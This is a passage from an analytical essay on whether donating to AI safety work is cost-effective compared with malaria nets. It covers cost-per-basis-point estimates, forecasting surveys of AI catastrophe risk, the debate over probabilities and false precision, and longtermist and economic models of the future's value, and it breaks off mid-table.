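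Both cases treat extinction as certain on a set date unless research prevents it, so a 5 percent cut in risk counts as five percentage points. If the 5 percent was meant as a relative cut, and the risk is 10 percent, both results are ten times too high. A year of work in the low case would then save only about four years of life, which is much worse than the £3,000 donation.

### Average, marginal and typical researchers

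This estimate divides the field's total achievement by the number of researchers to get the average researcher's contribution. When a commenter objected to the same method in the 2022 career estimate, its author added a correction. Users now estimate how much worse the field would do at half its size, and the spreadsheet uses this to calculate what the last person to join contributes.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could write a realistic formula for this. Returns might even increase for a while, because a brilliant researcher who could never solve the problem alone might succeed with an organization. If so, a newcomer could add more than the average.

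The average researcher's impact can also be far from the typical researcher's. A reader of the April estimate suspected that much of what is called AI safety is really product safety. The author replied that anyone who thought only 200 of the roughly 2,000 researchers were doing anything worthwhile could adjust the estimate. If so, the typical researcher achieves nothing, and each of the 200 achieves ten times the original average, because the total is divided by 200 instead of 2,000. A newcomer with a 1 in 10 chance of becoming one of the useful researchers still has an expected impact equal to the original average.

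As the 2022 author argued, the average is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about their own ability, but most people know something about it. A commenter pointed out that a person who has published research and can get into a top PhD program should expect to achieve much more than someone for whom neither is true.

### Starting from the whole community

Sempere avoids modeling individuals in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, because one person's effect on the risk is too small to have any feel for. He estimates what the AI safety community as a whole has achieved and what it has cost, using four ranges:

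- 0.01 to 2 percentage points of existential risk removed,
- 300 to 10,000 people,
- $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year,
- 3 to 7 years of work per person so far.

The result is a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. Of the four inputs, the risk reduction has the widest range and the least evidence. In a footnote, Sempere bases the lower bound on the community's effect being "not completely insignificant". He says the effect is definitely below 5 percent and settles on 2 percent as a reasonable upper bound. SoGive suspected that the true reduction could be larger and the community smaller, either of which would lower the cost per basis point.

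This is an average cost for work already done, so it doesn't directly give the value of the next grant. Sempere uses MATS to get from one to the other. He thinks its selection and mentoring probably make it at least as cost-effective as the community's average, and that it could take more money.

The other estimates can go on the same scale if a year of research costs $110,000, the middle of Sempere's range:

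| Estimate | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| Student's calculator, 0.75% risk | $1 billion |
| Student's calculator, 25% risk | $31 million |
| Second April estimate, low inputs | $22 billion |
| Second April estimate, middle inputs | $5.5 million |
| Sempere, median | $27 million |

Only the $22 billion figure is above the $4 billion at which malaria nets save present lives more cheaply.

### Why one model gives three prices

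The same set of simulated results from Sempere gives a median cost of $27 million per basis point, a mean cost of about $94 billion per basis point, and an average yield of 0.136 basis points per million dollars (about $7 million per basis point).

The mean cost is enormous because of the simulations in which the community achieved almost nothing. If $800 million of work removed a thousandth of a basis point, the cost per basis point was $800 billion, and a few results like that outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. The cost per basis point goes to infinity as the risk reduction approaches zero, so the mean depends mostly on how close to zero the smallest simulated reductions are. No donor has promised to buy exactly one basis point at any price, though the mean would matter to someone who had.

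The $7 million price is the useful one for a donor with a fixed amount to spend, because a simulation in which the community achieved almost nothing adds almost nothing to the average reduction. With $10 million, the expected reduction is 1.36 basis points.

By contrast, the median of $27 million per basis point means that the cost is lower in half of the simulations and higher in the other half. The donor will therefore probably get less than the expected 1.36 basis points, because the simulations in which the community was very effective raise the average a lot. Those simulations depend on the upper end of Sempere's range, 2 percentage points. A donor who finds that figure implausible should lower it and run the model again rather than switch to the median, which would hide the disagreement.

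### Rethink Priorities' model

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released software for comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range of values for each input, and the software draws 150,000 random combinations and calculates a result for each. It also randomly selects whether the project succeeds, does nothing or backfires. Multiplying each result by the chance of success would give a similar average, but it wouldn't show how often the project achieves nothing.

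One of the ready-made examples is an AI safety "megaproject" costing at least $8 billion. By default, it has a 97.3 percent chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70 percent chance that it lowers the risk and a 30 percent chance that it raises it. The increase would be 30 percent as large as the reduction from a success. The project therefore has a 1.9 percent chance of helping and a 0.8 percent chance of doing harm. Because the harm would be smaller than the benefit, including it reduces the expected benefit by only about 13 percent.

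When one user ran the example, the project made no difference in more than 99.6 percent of simulations. This is higher than 97.3 percent because even a project that works makes no difference if no catastrophe was coming, or if one happens anyway. The average across all simulations was still 154 years of healthy life per $1,000, compared with 21 for a charity that just meets GiveWell's standard.

In the discussion under Rethink Priorities' announcement, a reader thought that $8 billion should buy more than a 3 percent chance of success. Rethink Priorities replied that the money might not be enough if the technical problem is very hard, and might not be needed if it is easy. The project matters only if the difficulty is somewhere in between and AI developers adopt the solution. This is a good reason for pessimism, but it doesn't justify the specific figure of 3 percent. Another reader noticed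 that the default values gave the megaproject a lower chance of having any effect than a small AI project, and a member of the team agreed that this looked wrong.

The team wanted the defaults to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion but could not agree on them, and told readers to put "very little trust" in them. A critic warned that many people would use them anyway.

One example is the 0.6 percent reduction in existential risk that Sempere converted wrongly. A reader calculated it from the defaults in a comment under the announcement, leaving out the chance of harm. The corrected price of at least $133 million per basis point assumes that the reader meant 0.6 percentage points. But the model measures a project's effect as a proportional cut in yearly risk, so the figure may be 0.6 percent of the total risk. If the total risk is 10 percent, the price would then be at least $1.3 billion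 per basis point. Rethink Priorities has not endorsed any of these prices.

The model's results are much less stable when users extend it far into the future. Rethink Priorities found that the average of 150,000 simulations could then be positive on one run and negative on the next, and that it stabilized only after billions of simulations. The software also draws each input independently, so it ignores the possibility that projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space. Such a correlation could make the expected value hugely negative, even if the distribution of each input stayed the same.

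In May 2026, Rethink Priorities introduced a newer model along with a fund that spreads donations across causes. The model scores whole funds, including an AI safety fund run by the adviser Longview Philanthropy. It estimates what the next dollar would achieve and how quickly that falls as a fund grows, which keeps marginal value separate from average value. The rate of decline still comes from the judgment of staff, outside experts and fund managers. Like the student's calculator, the model also marks down other charities for the chance that an AI catastrophe undoes their work.

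### Stopping before the end of the chain

Some estimates leave out the hardest inputs. *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a proposal about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), estimates the chance of a ban but not how much a ban would lower the risk. Converting its estimate to basis points would require guessing that too. A reader objected that the only support for the headline was a footnote saying that the probabilities came mostly from gut feeling. The reader wanted a record of accurate forecasts, such as annual reports showing that the group's past predictions about its own costs and successes had usually been right.

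Other estimates measure research output, such as the additional years of research a training program produces per million dollars, adjusted for the participants' ability, the relevance of their work and the chance that they stay in the field. Sempere recommends estimating intermediate results like these, but says only "maybe" to estimating the reduction in existential risk directly. He warns that people who carry the calculations far enough may stop trusting their own estimates.

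A funder choosing between two similar programs loses very little by stopping the estimate at years of research. If one program produces 20 years of research per million dollars and the other produces 10 years of the same quality, the first is twice as good whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.75 percent or 25 percent. That chance, the value of a doubling and the number of people at stake are the same for both programs, so they cancel out. They don't cancel out when a donor is choosing between a training program and malaria nets, so that donor needs an actual figure for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

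## Where the probabilities of AI catastrophe come from

Well-known AI researchers disagree widely about the chance that AI will destroy humanity. A person's probability of an AI catastrophe is known in slang as their "p(doom)". An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at 0 percent, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50 percent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100 percent. All five know the subject well, so a donor can't decide whom to believe by expertise alone.

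Researchers have tried to get more useful numbers by asking many people the same questions, letting them argue, and scoring the forecasts that can be scored.

### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to estimate these probabilities is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June through October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about half of the 169 participants were experts on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with very good records on short-range questions.

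According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their forecasts alone. They then debated online, first in groups of only superforecasters or only experts and later in mixed groups, before submitting their forecasts again. They could earn money for persuading others. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so for the long-range questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

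The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3 percent, about eight times as much. Estimates varied even more within each group. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The top quarter of superforecasters' estimates started at only 1 percent, and the bottom quarter was too close to zero to see on the graph.

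Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if people were weighing evidence carefully, but less so if people look for confirmation of their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. They support the second account by noting that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The pattern in the forecasts could also arise without bias, since someone who thinks only far more capable AI is dangerous would expect little risk in the next few years. The overestimate is harder to explain without bias.

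In a follow-up to the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for the source of their disagreement. The institute reported that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent, a more than 150-fold difference. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the tournament's, because existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction.

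### One question, two formats

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose answers depended heavily on how it asked. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median 2 percent chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. In a follow-up with the same sample, the institute first listed some probabilities for comparison, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X." The median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

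We can't separate the effect of using odds from that of seeing a list of rare events, because both were introduced at once. Either way, it is hard to believe that the 2 percent was a considered opinion.

One of the institute's employees, speaking in a personal capacity, expected this effect to be smaller in the tournament itself, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That seems likely, but the graduates' survey can't confirm it. Even if the effect on experts were a thousand times weaker, it would still be 600-fold, much larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

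### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Nobody will be able to score the extinction forecasts for a long time, if ever. But 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the predictions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcome on three standard tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

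| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The short-range results give little reason to trust the experts' 3 percent over the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The experts did better on all four AI questions, but those results mostly reflect one fact, that language models improved very quickly. Over all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as nuclear weapons and clean energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, or another of predicting that current trends would continue. The institute also found no significant correlation between participants'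 accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of any long-term risk.

The scoring gives a reason to revise the low extinction forecasts upward, though it doesn't show whose forecast to use. Someone who gave a low probability of catastrophe partly because they expected slow progress in AI now has less reason for that estimate.

### Surveys since the tournament

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." Half gave 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective for granted.

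AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses a related worry, that only a handful of people answered the questions about extinction, by noting that nearly everyone who answered any question also answered those. But this doesn't account for people like Dietterich, who never started the survey. About 20,000 researchers received invitations and 2,778 took part, so the answers of the other 86 percent could easily change the median.

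It isn't clear which way the missing people lean. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worried, or perhaps worried people are more likely to learn the arguments, and a survey taken at one time can't show which.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its survey of May and June 2026 defined an AI catastrophe as an event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10 percent if progress is rapid. Rapid progress here means AI that can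 match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

The panel may still be underestimating AI. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. A new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Over the previous nine months, experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact, superforecasters by more.

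People who work on existential risk give the highest numbers. Before a February 2026 summit for leaders in that field, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5 to 95 percent. People who think the risk is tiny rarely choose to work on it, so these answers are weak evidence of what a neutral expert would think. The same is true of individual warnings, such as the one reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), which covers the next decade.

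| Group | Outcome | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics in the 22-person follow-up | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
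| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% |
| Concerned group in the follow-up | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

The estimates are for different outcomes, and a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is much less bad than extinction. The panel's 10 percent therefore can't replace the tournament's 3 percent in a calculation that multiplies by 8 billion lives.

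To show how much the choice of probability matters, suppose a $100 million program would remove 1 percent of the risk of extinction from AI, whatever that risk is. If the risk is 25 percent, the program costs $4 million per basis point of risk removed. At 3 percent it costs $33 million per basis point, at 0.38 percent about $260 million, and at 0.12 percent about $830 million. These are all well under $4 billion per basis point, the cost above which malaria nets save present lives more cheaply. The program would exceed that cost only if the risk were below 0.025 percent. The graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million is far lower than that, and implies a cost of $30 trillion per basis point.

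So a donor comparing this program with malaria nets doesn't need to choose between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates, but one comparing it with work on pandemics might.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all these numbers. They see three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic and argue that none works for extinction from AI.

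The usual way to estimate a probability is to count how often similar things have happened. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, the reference class. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these is evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

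A good theory can help people estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists can estimate the frequency of enormous impacts because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand how frequency falls with size. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no comparable theory exists.

That leaves judgment. A skeptic might accept the judgment of someone with a good track record, but a record on elections doesn't show skill at predicting extinction, and ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except for never going below 1 percent. The second could be overestimating one-in-a-million risks by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts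 to tell reliably that the first is better using a common logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion using the Brier score, another common rule.

Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of which aren't about rare events. If both answered the same questions, and the true probabilities were spread evenly between zero and 1 percent, about a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Testing people on rare events is therefore possible but laborious. Even then, someone who is good at forecasting rare industrial accidents, for example, may not be good at forecasting AI.

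Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might err in the other direction, but find them less persuasive and leave them out, arguing that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom.

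This argument is about governments, which owe the public an explanation for burdensome restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts may be useful to private decision makers, and a donor to AI safety isn't forcing anyone to do anything. The point about legitimacy therefore doesn't apply to the donor, but the forecasts still lack a reference class, a theory and a track record.

### Can anyone avoid using a number?

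Molly Hickman, who moved from the Forecasting Research Institute to the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible." They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Words like "negligible" also mean different things to different people, so they hide disagreements that numbers would expose.

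A reader of the original essay similarly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader thought good policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

The reply also applies to donors, though a decision usually implies a limit rather than an exact number. Someone who wants to save as many present lives as possible and chooses nets over the $100 million program is acting as if the program removes less than a fortieth of a basis point of risk. They might think the risk is below 0.025 percent, or that the program would remove much less than 1 percent of it, and they don't have to say which. A donor with other aims, such as helping the poorest people first, isn't committed to either belief.

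Hickman's example of useful forecasting is the Metaculus community's prediction of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. While newspapers published contradictory opinions, the community put the probability at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. The example shows that probabilities can summarize confusing evidence about an unusual event. But these forecasters could watch troop movements and only had to look a few months ahead, whereas people don't agree on what would count as an early warning of an AI catastrophe.

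Both sides can be partly right. A decision can imply a probability even if nobody knows the right one, and a poorly supported estimate can still be the best available.

### False precision

A figure has false precision if it has more digits, or a narrower range, than the evidence supports. It is inaccurate if it is far from the truth. "Between 1 and 50 percent" has no false precision, but it is inaccurate if the true risk is one in a million. An estimate of 0.38 percent could be very close to the truth even though nobody has the evidence to justify the second digit. When the student in the previous section used 0.75 percent for a group that had said 25 percent, the problem was inaccuracy, and rounding to 1 percent would barely have helped.

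In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) studied 888,328 forecasts about world politics and found that rounding the probabilities consistently made the forecasts less accurate. They rounded to coarser values that matched common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts.

The Brier score shows why. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If a forecaster correctly gives an event a 70 percent chance, the expected score is 0.21. If the forecaster instead writes "likely" and everyone takes it to mean 80 percent, the expected score rises to 0.22. The difference is small, but it adds up over hundreds of thousands of forecasts.

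The result depends on the digits that rounding removed having contained real information. Forecasters of world politics can find out whether they were right and learn from it. A person who gives a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI has never had feedback on a similar forecast, and the college graduates' answers suggest that for some people even the order of magnitude carries little information.

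The extra digits hardly matter for an expected-value estimate. Rounding 0.38 percent to 0.4 percent changes the result by 5 percent, far less than an eightfold disagreement. But rounding it to 1 percent makes the program look 2.6 times as good, and rounding it to zero makes it look worthless. A sensible rule for small probabilities is to keep one significant digit and never round to a whole percentage.

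You also can't tell from a probability how much evidence is behind it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives two interpretations of a 25 percent forecast. One person might have evidence that makes them 25 percent certain of a catastrophe and 75 percent certain of safety. Another might be 0.1 percent certain of a catastrophe, 0.3 percent certain of safety, and ignorant about the rest. Both could report 25 percent, because their evidence splits one to three. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

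*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals that tested a common worry among critics, that exact numbers make people overconfident. Contrary to this worry, decision makers who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But using numbers made people more overconfident when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, especially if they were bad at it. The experiments did not study donors looking at extinction risks, who may react differently.

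### The missing forecast

These tournaments and surveys estimated how likely a catastrophe is, but not how much a grant would change that probability, which a donor also needs to know.

*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) shows how easily an estimate can assume the size of the risk reduction. Gowers, a mathematician who agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety, reasons that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The arithmetic is right for an absolute reduction of 0.1 percentage points. But the estimate depends on whether mathematicians can achieve that reduction, and knowing whether the total risk is 3 percent or 30 percent wouldn't show that they can.

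Some forecasting work comes closer to estimating the effect of an intervention. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional trees*, researchers interviewed 24 people about which events would most change their forecasts of AI-related extinction. The 2026 panel compared slow and rapid progress in AI. But how much an event would change a forecast isn't the same as how much causing that event would change the risk. News that governments had agreed on strict safety rules might lower a forecast partly because it showed that governments were already taking the problem seriously. A grant that produced the same rules might therefore reduce the risk by less than the forecasts suggest.

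Forecasts of AI catastrophe also lack a clear baseline. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasted AI with asteroids, where it is simple to ask what would happen if nobody did anything. AI companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. To estimate what a safety grant adds, a forecaster has to guess how much of the same work the companies would have done without it.

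The small size of the effect makes this even harder. A grant that lowers the risk from 3 percent to 2.99 percent removes one basis point, while the middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the tournament spanned 1,175 basis points. A drug trial can detect a small effect by using a comparison group, but there is no comparison group for the whole world.

A high estimate of the total risk doesn't solve the problem either, since someone might be that pessimistic because they think safety research won't work.

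Forecasters could at least try to estimate the effects of grants. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that rewarding people for predicting one another's answers worked as well as ordinary scoring when researchers tested it on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. The same method could produce numbers for AI safety programs, though agreement among forecasters wouldn't prove them right. Forecasters could also build a track record by predicting whether AI companies will adopt methods that grants paid for, since those predictions can be checked.

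## Counting the value of the future

A donor who knew exactly how much risk a grant removes would still have to decide what the reduction is worth. A one-basis-point reduction is worth 800,000 lives if only people alive today count, but it could be worth a trillion or more if everyone who might live later counts too. At that value, AI safety work estimated to cost $100 million per basis point could cost ten million times as much and still be a better buy than malaria nets.

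### How the numbers become astronomical

The best-known calculation is in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. This gives 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is therefore worth 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

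Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it assumes that nobody ever leaves Earth. If future minds run on computers spread through space, he estimates at least 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure has only a 1 percent chance of being right, he calculates that lowering existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His inputs give 10³⁰, so he understated the result by a factor of ten billion, though the error doesn't affect his argument.

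Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, consider several possible futures:

| Future | Duration | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 1 million years | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

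The largest future that a person takes at all seriously largely determines the expected number of future lives. A credence of 0.01 percent that humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the total, so the probabilities of smaller futures hardly matter. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They also test their argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, for readers who don't want tiny credences in space settlement to determine the result. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper gets 10¹⁴ differently, from a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts a billion years with ten billion lives per century. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney call 10¹⁶ a typical lower-end estimate.

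For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of catastrophe this century is 0.1 percent and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 1 percent of that risk. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports estimates of this kind. These inputs imply a price of $10 billion per basis point, which is high compared with most of the estimates above. Even so, with 10¹⁴ future lives, each $100 saves 100 people in expectation, compared with 0.025 if it is spent on nets at $4,000 per life.

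The paper's other examples depend more on a huge future. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, $100 spent on preventing pandemics saves an expected 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than the same amount spent on bed nets, and $100 spent on finding asteroids saves 0.00003.

If only the 8 billion people alive today count, $100 spent on AI safety in this example saves 0.008 lives, about a third as many as $100 spent on nets. The two are equal if about 25 billion lives are at stake, which is only about three times the present population. A donor can therefore reject every scenario in the table and still think AI safety is the better choice.

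### Arguments that stop at the present

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones gives future generations no weight in his main calculation. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. Jones points out that, at that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per head. He also notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

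Reducing a risk can be worth $100,000 without justifying that much spending, since the money may not work. Jones therefore uses this formula, in which s is the share of income that society should spend on reducing the risk:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. He puts the risk at 1 percent and the value of a life at 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by these two figures gives 1.8 percent.

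In the full model, the risk arrives after ten years and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. With these inputs, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs, in which optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent. In a third of the simulations, it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion as at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

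The 15.8 percent can't be right by Jones's own figures. He calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about 160 percent. The equations in his January 2025 draft appear to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With all ten years' costs included, optimal spending in the model would be zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

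The short formula has the same problem. Spread over ten years, its 1.8 percent becomes 0.18 percent, or about $56 billion a year for the United States. That is still about 30 times what the philanthropic funders mentioned earlier expect to give in 2026. So Jones may well be right that society spends too little, but that conclusion depends on his guess about effectiveness, and his larger figures are unreliable.

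Even a corrected model would only show what AI safety is worth to a society. A donor would still have to compare the cost of improving it with the cost of malaria bed nets.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think governments should avoid the astronomical argument because it would justify policies that a democracy can't adopt. If a trillion lives depend on each basis point of risk, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its own citizens for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. To that spending they would add whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people.

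This is sensible advice for a government, which spends other people's money, but it gives a private donor no reason to ignore future people. It also doesn't defeat every argument based on the value of the future. Someone can think it would be especially terrible for one generation to end human history and still not think that generation must sacrifice everything to prevent it.

### When risk never falls

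The astronomical figures depend on humanity surviving for a very long time once it gets through the present danger. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines what happens without that assumption. He accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully and that donors should maximize expected value.

He starts with a simple model due to the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

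v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries like this one if existential risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, which is the value of one century plus the value of the future that follows it. Multiplying the two gives the value of the project:

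f × r × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. Eliminating it is worth only one century.

Reducing existential risk by one basis point is worth less when the risk is higher. If v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century, an absolute reduction of f is worth fv/r. If a century contains 10 billion lives, one basis point is worth 500 million lives when the risk is 0.2 percent per century, but only 5 million when it is 20 percent. People who argue that existential risk is very high may therefore be weakening their own case that reducing it has astronomical value.

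Five million lives is far fewer than the trillion that Bostrom's 10¹⁶ implies, by a factor of 200,000, but it is still about six times the 800,000 lives that a basis point saves among people alive today. If bed nets save a life for $5,000, safety work would be as cost-effective as nets at $25 billion per basis point, and 250 times as cost-effective at $100 million. Thorstad's model removes the astronomical value but does not make AI safety a bad buy, and he allows that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable.

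Later centuries could also be better or more populous than this one. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad lets the value of a century grow in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, or to its square or cube. Cubic growth could describe a civilization spreading through space in every direction. A 10 percent relative cut in this century's risk is then worth the following number of present-day centuries:

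| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

The formulas are fv/r for linear growth and fv(2 − r)/r² for quadratic growth. The astronomical values are on the right of the table, where risk is already low. With exponential growth, the value becomes infinite once growth outpaces risk, but Thorstad considers permanent exponential growth implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1 percent a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

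He also considers a project that lowers the risk in every future century. This is worth more, but if the risk starts at 20 percent per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 18 percent, is still worth only five-ninths of the value of one century.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that technological civilizations go through a "time of perils", in which they are powerful enough to destroy themselves but not yet wise enough to avoid it. If humanity survives this period, existential risk could fall very low and stay there.

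To model this, *High risk, low reward* assumes a risk of r for N centuries, including this one, and a much lower risk afterward. Let S be the value of a future at the lower risk. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first part is at most v. The second part can be enormous, because it is the extra chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by the value of everything that happens there. The table gives, in centuries, the value of a 10 percent cut when the risk during the time of perils is 20 percent.

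| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
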